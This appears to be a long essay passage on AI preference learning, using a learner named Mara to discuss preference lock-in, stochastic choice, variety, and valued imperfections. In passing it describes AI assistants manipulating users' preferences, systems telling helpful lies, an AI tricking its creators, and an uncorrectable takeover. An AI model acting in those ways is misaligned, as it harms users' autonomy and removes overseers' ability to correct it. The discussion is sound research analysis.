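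The drawback, as Armstrong says, is that the system learns the person's past reward function rather than their current one. If Mara joined a band in the spring and began to love practising, the assistant would go on planning around her winter preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe this lock-in for initial rewards. Updating the record every year would help with ordinary changes, but it would also let the assistant influence what it learns again. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining may not free someone who is already locked in, because she may repeat the preference that the system gave her.

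An old record also lacks answers to questions nobody had asked. Mara's ten evenings contain nothing about software that corrects wrong notes. Armstrong considers using what the person would have endorsed during that year if asked, but notes that the choice of questions could then influence the answer. Data that the assistant couldn't influence may still reflect other influences, such as the video app that had been competing for Mara's evenings long before the assistant arrived.

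The method seems most useful as a check. If the assistant's current estimate differs greatly from the one based on the old record, that is a reason to investigate what changed and whether the assistant was responsible.

### Governing the change itself

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so designers should govern the process of change instead of trying to prevent it. They call this approach *constructive alignment*. Their model tracks the world, the person's beliefs and several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. It also separates what the AI does from how designers have arranged the interaction, such as the order of items on a screen. The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

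- *Inner coherence* limits how much conflict builds up between her layers of preference.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied she is, at the end of the period, with how things went.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast her preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity* means that factual errors behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.
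- *Empowerment under uncertainty* means that the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but the designers choose them, and the person may not hold them.

One objection is that somebody still has to say which changes are legitimate. Bounded influence seems to avoid this by measuring only the size of a change. It requires the distance between a person's preferences under the system and under the baseline, summed over time, to stay within a budget B.

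Suppose Mara's assistant measures this distance by how far her share of video evenings moves from the original 60%. Over the four months in the table, the total is about 60 percentage points if the assistant offers videos first and about 69 if it offers practice first. A limit of 65 would therefore allow the assistant to draw her towards videos but not towards the piano. Yet with practice first, she ends up practising on 64% of evenings, within the 60–80% she wants on reflection. A limit on the size of a change doesn't take into account whether she would welcome it.

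The other constraints don't settle this either. Offering videos first tells Mara nothing false, so epistemic integrity allows it. Reflective endorsement, much like the final-reward objective, relies on her judgement at the end, when she may already like her new habit. Inner coherence could even favour the wrong change, because Mara would have less inner conflict if she no longer wanted to practise.

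Choosing a baseline also involves a judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest that doing nothing may be a suitable baseline in some settings, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They accept that doing nothing is an inadequate baseline where a person's existing course involves addiction, violence or discrimination. They say their framework does not decide which changes count as improvements, but is meant to make such decisions explicit.

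The objection is correct, but the proposal still has some use because users and outsiders can inspect and dispute a written budget and a named baseline. That is harder when the influence is a side effect of maximising engagement. The proposal is still a sketch. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they report no experiment with the full framework.

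Mara could make some of these decisions herself if the assistant asked her, before changing anything, which kinds of influence she would accept. She might agree to a reminder at nine o'clock but not to the assistant putting one activity first on the screen without telling her. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such a wish directly, because its reward functions don't assign a value to changes from one reward function to another. The researchers suggest extending it to do so. Mara's permission would need an expiry date, because otherwise it would still bind her after her preferences had changed.

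## Variety: telling a taste for change from random error

Mara's preferences can also change from one evening to the next without any lasting shift. She may want videos tonight because she practised yesterday, or she may like a week with some of each. The standard noisy-choice model treats such changes as errors. With β = 1, the assistant infers that videos are worth 0.405 more to her than practice on every evening. It would then treat the four practice evenings as mistakes and conclude that it could help by steering her to videos each time. But her choices fit the same formula if she enjoys the mixture, in which case steering her to videos would make her worse off.

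### The same probabilities from a taste for mixing

Suppose Mara chooses a mixture, with a probability p for each activity, instead of a single activity. She cares about the average value of what she does, and she also gets a bonus for mixing:

total value = sum of (p × value) + entropy ÷ β

entropy = −sum of (p × ln p)

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the mixture is. It is 0 if she does the same thing every evening. With two activities, it reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when they are equally likely.

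The Boltzmann formula gives exactly the mixture with the highest total. If she moves a little probability from practice to videos, the average value changes in proportion to the difference in value (videos minus practice), and the bonus changes in proportion to −ln(p of videos ÷ p of practice) ÷ β. At the best mixture these two effects cancel, so ln(p of videos ÷ p of practice) equals β times the difference in value. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a family of such bonuses, of which entropy is the most common in the literature.

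For Mara, with β = 1, practice worth 0 and videos worth 0.405, the figures are as follows.

| Share of video evenings | Average value | Bonus for mixing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.162 | 0.673 | 0.835 |
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.693 | 0.896 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.673 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 0.324 | 0.500 | 0.825 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |

If her practice evenings are errors, only the average value matters, and watching videos every evening would raise it from 0.243 to 0.405, a gain of 0.16. If she values the mixture, the total matters, and the same change would lower it from 0.916 to 0.405, a loss of 0.51. Because the loss is about three times the gain, the assistant should switch her to videos only if it puts the chance that she values the mixture below 24%. This threshold is the same for every β.

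Fudenberg and colleagues mention two more interpretations. A person may tolerate some errors to save the effort of choosing carefully. Mara would then welcome an assistant that chose for her. Or she may always pick what she wants most at that moment, while her tastes shift at random between occasions. Random shifts of a particular kind also produce the Boltzmann formula. Videos every evening would again leave her 0.51 worse off on average, because she would miss the piano on the evenings when she wanted it.

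Maximum causal entropy methods include a bonus for mixing between actions. Researchers who keep the inferred rewards but drop this bonus are assuming that the person placed no value on the variation.

### Changing an answer on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people vary their choices deliberately. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one "hard" pair, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens with equal probability and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, so both averaged 43.75. In one "easy" pair, the students could have 85 tokens for certain or a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96. Each student received the winnings from only one of these choices, drawn at random, so nobody could spread their risk across several payouts by varying their answers.

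When the same question came up three times with other questions in between, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. In another part of the experiment, the researchers asked each question three times in a row, after telling the students they would. The students could hardly have forgotten the question, and their tastes had little time to change, but 71% still changed their answer at least once. Almost all of these changes were on hard questions. Only 6% of the students changed an answer on an easy one, and none did when one lottery paid more whatever happened.

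Other results also suggest that students varied their answers deliberately. 29% of the students gave up a token at least once to have a simulated coin decide for them. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had varied their answers to consecutive questions said they had meant to, typically to hedge or diversify. When the researchers repeated one hard question with stakes ten times higher, half of the participants still varied their answers.

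*Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) measured how far apart in value two options can be before people stop mixing them. Participants compared various certain amounts with a lottery that had equal chances of paying $20 or nothing. For each amount, they could set the probability of getting it instead of the lottery, in steps of 10%. Under standard expected-utility theory, a person should want to mix at no more than one amount, the one they consider exactly as good as the lottery. On average, participants wanted to mix at every amount from $5.30 to $11.90. About three quarters of them mixed over a range of values in at least two of three such questions, while 21% never did.

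Agranov and Ortoleva point out that people may randomise because they can't rank the options, so these ranges may not show a liking for mixtures. If that is true of Mara, help in deciding might serve her better than a schedule that preserves her six-four split.

People also mix their choices outside the laboratory. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a German clearing house for university places that asked students for several rankings of universities at once and used only one. In 14% of cases, the rankings contradicted one another, although the students had no strategic reason for this. People who mix in one kind of decision also tend to mix in others, so the assistant could learn something about Mara's evenings from how she orders lunch.

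### The case for ordinary noise

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that ordinary noise is enough to explain why people usually answer inconsistently. They object that the hard questions in the Los Angeles experiment were simply the ones with closely matched options, where noise alone makes people switch more often. The average payments differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and at least 15 in the easy ones.

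This objection removes one argument for deliberate mixing, but it doesn't favour noise over an entropy bonus. Both lead to the same formula, which implies more variation between close options.

Their first experiment is better evidence. They gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each, with the repetitions scattered among other questions. Then, for each pair, the students chose an urn with four balls, which set their chance of getting one lottery rather than the other at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the students had varied their earlier answers to obtain a mixture they liked, the share of times they picked each lottery should be close to the chance they chose with the urn.

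The students chose a mixed urn 945 times. The urn's proportions matched the student's four earlier choices in only 15% of these cases, and in 61% the student had picked the same lottery all four times. Students who randomised would also often fail to match, because someone who mentally tossed a fair coin each time would split four choices evenly only 37.5% of the time. But if the students had randomised with the probabilities in their chosen urns, about 40% of the cases would have matched, far more than the 15% that did.

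In a later experiment, 221 people could let a coin decide between two lotteries. They did so 12% of the time when the coin was free and about 4% of the time when it cost money, and 165 of them never paid for it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when offered the option. They find the announced repetitions convincing evidence of this, though they note that the announcement may have hinted that participants should vary their answers.

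Mara's evenings are more like the scattered repetitions, because nobody tells her that tomorrow's choice will be the same as today's. The results from those repetitions favour noise as the explanation. But the experiments leave out a major reason for variety, growing tired of the same thing. Participants received the result of only one choice between lotteries, or a few at most, whereas Mara lives through all ten evenings.

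### When one evening changes the next

*Satiation* means that something becomes less rewarding when a person has recently had a lot of it. Armstrong gives the example of someone who prefers oranges to apples, but only after eating apples all week. This person's values are stable, because the same rule holds every week, but the reward from an apple depends on what they have eaten lately.

Suppose Mara watches videos on 90% of evenings after a practice evening and 40% of evenings after a video evening. In the long run, she watches them on 60% of evenings (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40%). By the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, videos are worth 2.197 more than practice after a practice evening and 0.405 less after a video evening.

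An assistant that ignored the previous evening would see only the 60% and infer that videos are always worth 0.405 more. After a video evening, they are actually worth 0.405 less. If the assistant then persuaded her to watch videos every evening, it would be wrong each time, because each evening would follow a video evening.

Suppose practice is always worth 0. Mara's present habits then give her an average of 0.69 an evening, compared with −0.41 if she watched videos every evening and 1.10 if she alternated strictly. So her variety is valuable, but she still makes a mistake when she watches videos two evenings running.

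The order of her evenings gives evidence of satiation that the total number spent watching videos does not. Under a model without memory, she is equally likely to watch videos whatever she did the evening before. If the satiation model with these numbers is right, about three weeks of evenings would typically favour it by 20 to 1 over the model without memory.

An observer can also fail to notice variety. *It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error* points out that people who have learned what they enjoy tend to repeat it, so they may appear to love familiarity. Its author likes variety but often eats the same foods, rotating among a set of favourites. Similarly, Mara's six video evenings could include a concert, a comedy and four documentaries. An assistant that recorded them all as "videos" might overestimate how much she likes sameness.

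### Planning for more variety than one enjoys

Asking Mara how much variety she wants would not settle the matter, because people often ask for too much of it in advance. Itamar Simonson reported in 1990 that students who chose snacks for several weekly class meetings at once picked a wider variety than students who chose each snack on the day. In 1995, Daniel Read and George Loewenstein called this *diversification bias*. Part of their explanation is that people planning ahead imagine the occasions as closer together than they will be, and so overestimate how tired they will get of their favourite. If Mara planned her next ten evenings on a Sunday, she might therefore alternate more strictly than she would enjoy.

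A taste for mixing can be an error. Agranov and Ortoleva cite a 2002 study by Ariel Rubinstein in which people diversified their answers even though this was certain to make their prospects worse. Suppose someone has to guess the colours of cards that each have a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being black. Guessing red every time is right 60% of the time, while guessing red for 60% of the cards and black for the rest feels more balanced but is right only 52% of the time.

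People can also expect too little change. Someone who wants an apple today may wrongly predict they will want another tomorrow. For both reasons, the assistant would learn more by asking Mara on several evenings than by relying on one plan.

### A future without boredom

An assistant that treated Mara's taste for variety as error would spoil some of her evenings. Yudkowsky worries about a much more powerful AI that lacked this taste altogether. In *Value is Fragile*, he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. One of his main examples is an AI with every human value except boredom. It finds the most exciting experience possible, which people might agree is worth having once, and fills the universe with minds that have it over and over.

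An intelligent system has to explore to find out what works, but Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't need boredom to do this. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would spend some of its resources looking for better methods, and would use the best known one repeatedly. People may have evolved boredom because it made them explore, but they now value novelty for its own sake.

An entropy bonus would not capture this value. Suppose a system offered a hundred copies of one video-game level that differed only in the colour of a few pixels, and played each equally often. The entropy would be ln 100 ≈ 4.6, more than six times the most Mara could get from two activities. Yet people would see them all as the same level. Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty that teaches them something, and mainly at a middle level, since hardly anyone tires of breathing or of thinking. People also differ a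 good deal in how much novelty they want. Some will happily play the same racing game thousands of times, although each race against friends is a little different.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that value is this fragile. In the usual examples, someone lists human values and leaves one out. She expects a system to get much closer to human values if it learns what human flourishing looks like from many scenarios. A person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a model trained on pictures of faces usually produces something that looks like a face. Grace also thinks that imperfect values would do less damage if people could keep correcting the system, which they could not do if it suddenly took over the world.

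One objection to her comparison is that a system that searches hard enough for high scores may find the places where its learned model of human values is wrong. Another is that the system can miss a value even when its examples show it. Records of people's choices show variety, just as pictures of faces show nostrils. But if the designers' model of choice attributes all variety to random error, the system will leave boredom out of the values it learns, however closely the model fits the records. Learning from examples makes designers less likely to forget a value, but they can still mistake one for random error.

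### When chatbots give the same answers

Training on people's preferences could narrow a chatbot's answers in a similar way. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a poem that compares time to a river and 40% prefer one that compares it to a thief. The difference in reward is again 0.405, and a chatbot trained only to maximise reward would compare time to a river every time.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which works much like a bonus for mixing. If the original model wrote both poems equally often, the trained chatbot would write about rivers 60% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

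Researchers disagree about how much the range of current models' answers has narrowed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and described this as a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, models were asked to "Write a metaphor involving time", and their answers supposedly fell into two clusters.

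Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the main results. They labelled each metaphor by what it compares time to and analysed the answers statistically, and neither method supported the claim that the answers form two clusters. They also objected that the original work compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if both are original. Much of the reported similarity came from this choice of comparison, though some remained.

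The original researchers concluded that changing how people use the models would not be enough, so developers would have to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased the measured diversity, which suggests that the models can produce more variety than their default answers show. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. The river example shows how preference training could narrow answers, but neither study isolates the effect of that training, so we can't tell from them how much narrowing it has caused.

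### Offers that separate the explanations

The assistant could find out why Mara varies her evenings by offering her schedules that would suit her under one explanation but not another. The table shows how much each schedule would change the average value of her evenings, using the numbers above with β = 1.

| Why her evenings vary | Videos every evening | A random draw with a 60% chance of videos | Strict alternation |
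|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | +0.16 | 0 | −0.04 |
| She values the mixture | −0.51 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Her tastes shift at random | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| Satiation | −1.10 | −0.31 | +0.40 |

If she was happier with strict alternation than with her usual evenings, satiation would be the best explanation. If she refused to watch videos every evening but didn't mind a random draw, she probably values the mixture. If she disliked all three schedules, her tastes may shift in ways that only she can notice at the time, or she may want to be free to follow a whim. Differences of 0.02 or 0.04 would be too small to detect, but most of the others should be noticeable within a few weeks.

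The urn experiment suggests another test. The assistant could ask Mara how many of the next four evenings she wants to spend on videos, keep her answer to itself, and compare it with what she does. One set of four evenings would prove little, since even someone who was deliberately mixing her activities would often miss her target. But a mismatch over many sets would be evidence against deliberate mixing.

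The wording of an offer can affect how often people accept it. Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment in which people could answer "I am not sure what to choose" and get one of the two options at random. They gave this answer less than 10% of the time, far less often than people use a free coin flip or a choice of probabilities in some other experiments. Diversification bias could also lead Mara to accept an alternating schedule that she wouldn't enjoy. Letting her try each schedule for a week or two, and asking soon after each evening how it went, would therefore be better than relying on whether she accepts the offer.

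Even if Mara liked alternating, satiation might not be the reason. Alternating would give her five practice evenings in ten instead of four, which she would also like if she wants to practise but keeps giving in to her phone. To tell these explanations apart, the assistant could then offer her a week of practice every evening. This would lower the average value of her evenings by 0.69 under the satiation model, but raise it by 1.2 under the earlier present-bias model, in which an evening's practice is worth 2 more to her than videos.

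## Imperfections that people want to keep

Mara's taste for variety isn't a flaw, though an assistant with the wrong model of her could mistake it for one. Her wrong notes are flaws, and she practises partly to play fewer of them. Having to find them without software is a valued imperfection, a difficulty she would keep even if well informed.

Philosophers have described at least four reasons for keeping a flaw or limit. A person may enjoy a difficulty, be attached to a particular thing, regard a trait as part of who she is, or want to be free to settle for less than the best. A learner misreads each reason in a different way.

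### Difficulty for its own sake

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits used examples such as golf to define games. A player has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, but accepts rules that forbid the most efficient means because those rules make the activity possible. A golfer could get the ball into the hole much sooner by carrying it there. An observer who assumed that golfers simply want balls in holes would mistake their choice to follow the rules for a lack of skill.

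Mara's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a recording contains ten wrong notes. Mara finds six of them by ear, and the software finds all ten. If her reward function counts only the wrong notes found, using the software is worth 10 and working alone is worth 6. A reward function that also considers how the notes are found can add a bonus b for each one she finds herself. Working alone is then worth 6 × (1 + b), which exceeds 10 whenever b is above 2/3. With b = 2, it is worth 18.

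The same function implies that she should search first and then let the software mark the other four, for a total of 22. If she turned that down too, the function would still be missing something. She might want to save the remaining notes for next week, or she might find searching pointless when the full answer is one click away.

The essay *Gratification* treats such preferences as a separate category because they concern how something happens rather than the result. Someone may want to win a game or solve a problem herself, and get little from having it done for her.

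Experiments suggest that people will also pay more for things they made themselves. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had some people assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box already assembled. Everyone then made a bid that could commit them to buying the box. The builders bid $0.78 on average and the others $0.48. In a second experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes and bid $0.23 for their own. Other people bid $0.05 for the same frogs and cranes, and $0.27 for ones made by experienced folders.

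The effect depended on finishing the work. People who had built a small Lego set bid $0.84 for it and $0.42 for their partner's. People who had built a set and then taken it apart bid $0.43 for their own and $0.29 for their partner's, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had to stop two steps before completing a storage box bid $0.59 for it, while those who finished bid $1.46. If Mara is similar, she may value searching for wrong notes only while she often succeeds.

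Part of the effect may come from people overestimating how much others would value what they made. Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold cranes and guess what a typical student would pay for them. Their average guess was $0.21, far above the $0.05 that other people had bid in the earlier experiment. Someone who keeps her crooked crane because she thinks it is well made has a false belief. If she still kept it after learning that nobody else wanted it, the crane would be an imperfect thing that she values.

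Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, confirmed the basic finding and traced it to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. If they are right, the experiments show more about how work attaches people to things than about a love of difficulty.

### Attachment to particular things and people

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better. They may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its place in their own lives. One of his examples was a pencil eraser that he had used for decades and didn't want to exchange for a better one. He didn't think this reason always outweighs others, so his view allows for replacing a bridge that is about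 to collapse.

Suppose Mara plays her grandmother's piano, which has a sticking key. Whenever she hires a practice room, she picks one with a piano whose keys all work. Many learners, including Abbeel and Ng's, give the same reward to any two options with the same features. Such a learner would correctly infer from her choice of practice rooms that she dislikes sticking keys, but it would then recommend a new piano, which she would hate. It would also give the same reward to her grandmother's piano and an exact copy.

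Adding a term for this particular piano would solve the problem. If a new one is better by 3 and her attachment to the old one is worth 5, she should keep the old one. But her choices among other pianos give no information about the size of that attachment, and she may never have faced a choice that would. People are attached to particular friends in the same way. Hardly anyone would exchange an unpunctual friend for a punctual stranger who told the same jokes.

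### Traits that are part of someone

In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf imagined a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. This person would have no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. She would also have trouble enjoying sarcastic humour, because it depends on a rather gloomy view of other people. Wolf concluded that people should not particularly want this life for themselves or for those they love.

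Suppose Mara has a dry sense of humour and apologises after about one joke in ten. An assistant that treated each apology as evidence of a mistake might soften everything she writes, removing nine jokes she stood by for every apology it prevented. The Claude users who regretted sending messages that a chatbot had drafted, and said "it wasn't me", seem to have noticed a similar loss.

An assistant that assesses changes one at a time could approve fifty small improvements that together leave someone with a personality they don't recognise. As a remedy, Armstrong proposes a "smooth minimum", which gives most weight to whichever part of a person's identity fares worst. This would make it harder for gains elsewhere to offset such losses.

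### Good enough, or just a whim

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing the first option that is good enough, which saves the effort of searching for the best. Michael Slote went further in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He imagined someone who has had a good lunch and isn't hungry mid-afternoon. She would enjoy a snack from the fridge beside her desk, and it would do her no harm, but she is fine as she is and doesn't take one. Slote thought turning it down could be rational.

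Suppose Mara opens a music book and plays the first piece she likes well enough, which is worth 6 to her, although a later one is worth 9. The noisy-choice model assumes she compared them all, so a learner using it will wrongly infer that she prefers the first piece or that her choices are careless. The assistant could show her the later piece. If she plays it gladly, she was saving effort, as Simon would expect, and she might welcome more suggestions. If she shrugs and carries on, she is more like Slote's office worker, content with what she already has.

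Predicting whims raises a further problem. The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) insists on his right to want something stupid so that nobody can calculate his desires from a table of his interests. Suppose the assistant learned to predict Mara's whims and had a film ready before she thought of watching one. She would watch the same film that evening, but without having thought of it herself.

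Some people would like AI systems themselves to settle for good enough. *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a short post that its author labels "half-baked", suggests that a system indifferent between many outcomes would have no incentive to trick its creators. One reader replied that it would have no incentive to avoid tricking them either, and that it would still need a rule for picking an outcome, which might pick a bad one. A system with modest aims could also misread what Mara is aiming for.

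### The second-largest slice of cake

The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes a dinner guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. Suppose the slices weigh 100, 130 and 160 grams, so he takes the 130. If someone else has already taken the largest, he takes the 100 and leaves the 130. He chooses each of these two slices when he could have had the other, which violates Samuelson's weak axiom. No reward function over slices alone can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each slice above the other.

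A reward can do this if it includes how he gets the slice. For example, he could get one point for every 10 grams and lose 5 points if he helps himself to the largest slice on the plate.

| Slices on the plate | 100 g | 130 g | 160 g | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 13 | 16 − 5 = 11 | 130 g |
| The two smaller ones | 10 | 13 − 5 = 8 | – | 100 g |

If the host puts the largest slice on his plate, nothing is subtracted and he gets 16. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it, and that a theory of maximising behaviour can allow for this. In one example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host gave him the most comfortable chair but won't rush to take it himself. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, explains this using two ways of describing an outcome.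 A "culmination" description covers only what the person ends up with, while a "comprehensive" one also includes how it came about.

But a reward function that is free to refer to anything about the process can also fit any behaviour, for instance by awarding a point for whatever the person did, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. A well-known joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser illustrates the danger. He orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress tells him there is also cherry.

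The pie and cake choices violate the same sort of consistency rule, but most people would be embarrassed by the first violation and happy to defend the second. This difference determines which choice is a bias under the approach in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, where something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. Many people have a meta-preference against letting unchosen options affect their choices, but also a higher-level preference that makes an exception for good manners. To learn this, an assistant would have to find out what the guest thinks of his own way of choosing.

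### Sour grapes

Under that rule, people could keep any flaw they were willing to defend. But people also defend flaws out of habit, resignation or fear of change. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if it has unintentionally shifted to fit what the person can get. The people Gabriel worries about, who lower their hopes under poverty or discrimination, have adaptive preferences.

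Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those that people learn by experience. The fox who decides that grapes are sour because he can't reach them has an adaptive preference, and he would change his mind as soon as he could reach them. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably still prefer it after a flat in the city becomes affordable.

Suppose Mara began praising the search for her own wrong notes in the week when she found that she couldn't afford a teacher. Her praise might be sour grapes, meaning that she values the search only because she can't have the help. The assistant could test this by offering her the software free for a month. If she never opened it, sour grapes would be a poor explanation. Now suppose her wrist has ached since childhood, when a teacher told her that all pianists ache. She calls the pain part of playing,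 but she would immediately buy a higher stool if she learned that it would cure the pain.

A person's response to the offer doesn't always show what she values. She can stay resigned after the reason for it is gone, and so refuse something she would have loved had she met it earlier. She may also accept something out of temptation, as Mara does with her phone. The assistant would therefore do better to make the offer on a quiet Sunday than at the end of a frustrating practice session.

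### Would she want the opposite change?

People also favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers who had to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with very reliable power, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one. It's unlikely that each group already happened to have the service that suited it.

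Bostrom and Ord propose a check for such bias. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, they ask her whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than those on either side. That isn't true of most possible levels, so it would be a coincidence if it were true of the present one. Bostrom and Ord apply the test mainly to objections to raising human intelligence, but they accept that people can sometimes pass it, because evolution has probably made the heart about the right size for the body, and the drawbacks of making some changes outweigh the benefits.

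To apply the test to Mara, let the quantity be how hard her wrong notes are to find. The software would make them easier to find. Deleting her recordings would make them harder to find, because she would have to catch every mistake while playing. If she objects to both changes, she needs to give the assistant an explanation, and she has a decent one. Mistakes that are too hard to find discourage her, and mistakes that are too easy to find give her no satisfaction. The present level isn't a coincidence either, because she picks her own pieces.

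Suppose she has a chance p of finding a wrong note, and finding it gives her satisfaction of 1 − p. Her average satisfaction per wrong note is then p × (1 − p). This is 0.24 at her present rate of six in ten, 0.16 at two in ten, and 0 if she is certain to find every one. It is highest, at 0.25, when she finds five in ten. So she more or less passes the test, though by this calculation slightly harder pieces would satisfy her slightly more.

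The test is inconclusive if we measure a different quantity. The share of her mistakes that software finds is already zero, so it can't be lowered. She does want to play fewer wrong notes, provided the improvement comes from practice. She objects to the means, which a test that compares levels can't assess. Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside the idea that the value of a result depends on how it came about. They are also concerned with ethical judgements about consequences, not one person's tastes.

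Experimenters randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random allocation should have left roughly half with the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord also allow that the students may have become attached to their gifts within minutes, and that this need not be irrational. The same defence would apply to someone who keeps a grandmother's piano out of attachment.

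Their *double reversal test* suits Mara better. In it, a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. Anyone who had opposed raising intelligence now has to say whether people should add new poison to prevent the gain.

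Suppose an infection dulls Mara's hearing for a winter, so that she finds only three wrong notes in ten. She installs the software and sets it to mark three more. In spring her hearing recovers. Keeping the software is now the familiar option, and with it she would catch more mistakes than she ever did alone. If she uninstalls it, a liking for the familiar can't explain her choice. If she keeps it, she may have refused it earlier only because it was unfamiliar, although a winter with the software could also have changed what she likes.

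### Aspirations instead of flaws

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think developers already give too much weight to what people prefer. They would train AI systems for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these four standards a floor that no preference should override. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward answers that agree with them, so a system trained on approval learns to agree with people rather than to be accurate and honest.

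Kazeev and Phan's case is strongest where a flaw harms other people. In a survey they cite, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and the use of connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They consider tolerance of corruption a rational adaptation to bad institutions, which makes it similar to Elster's sour grapes. An assistant that helped everyone pay bribes more smoothly would help those institutions survive. Local people's attachment to the custom would not justify this, because much of the harm falls on others.

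None of this justifies correcting Mara's recordings. Kazeev and Phan leave people a wide range of choices where no outside standard settles who is right and nothing violates the floor. Her habit deceives nobody and breaks no law. They want systems to optimise for outcomes instead of approval, and the software would find more wrong notes than she does, but they add that the user's goal determines which outcome counts. So the assistant would still have to learn whether Mara wants clean recordings or a better ear.

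Someone who values a flaw can also reply that she aspires to keep it. A person who reads novels instead of becoming a saint may not want to be a saint, so her choice needn't show weakness. Even people who have thought hard about their ideals can hold different ones. The philosopher Carlsmith reports that several of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated perfect experiences, or life in an "experience machine" without contact with reality. Yudkowsky thinks that either would destroy nearly everything of value.

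Kazeev and Phan avoid most of this trouble by keeping their list of standards short. They slip once, probably as a joke, when they say AI should adapt to local conventions such as date formats but not to imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". Bostrom and Ord use the same example to show how the cost of switching can justify keeping the worse system.

Comforting illusions are a harder case. Inflated confidence can keep people going, so a system judged only by outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient sticks to it. Kazeev and Phan forbid such lies, however good the result. Suppose Mara believes that she plays better than she does, and the belief keeps her practising. Under their rules, the assistant couldn't tell her that she was brilliant. It is less clear whether it could keep quiet,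 because they count strategic incompleteness as dishonest but allow a system to choose its emphasis and timing. Her illusion isn't a valued imperfection in the strict sense, because she would lose it if she became well informed. But she could know that beginners often overrate themselves and still ask the assistant not to judge her playing during her first year.

### What to ask before removing a flaw

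An assistant that finds a flaw in Mara's life could ask four questions before acting on it. The table gives plausible answers for the examples above.

| Flaw | Does she know the alternative? | Would she accept it if offered? | Who bears the cost of the flaw? | Could she undo the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding her own wrong notes | Yes | No | Mara | Yes, by uninstalling the software |
| Her grandmother's piano | Yes | No | Mara | No, once the piano is gone |
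| Dry jokes | Yes | No, but she might like a warning about the worst ones | Sometimes her friends | Not for messages already sent |
| Idle evenings | Yes | No | Mara | Yes |
| Her aching wrist | No | Yes | Mara | Yes |

A person can't prefer a flaw to an alternative she doesn't know about, so in the wrist example the assistant should begin by telling her about the stool. The second question is Elster's check for sour grapes. It should involve a real offer where possible, because a person gives up nothing by refusing an imaginary one.

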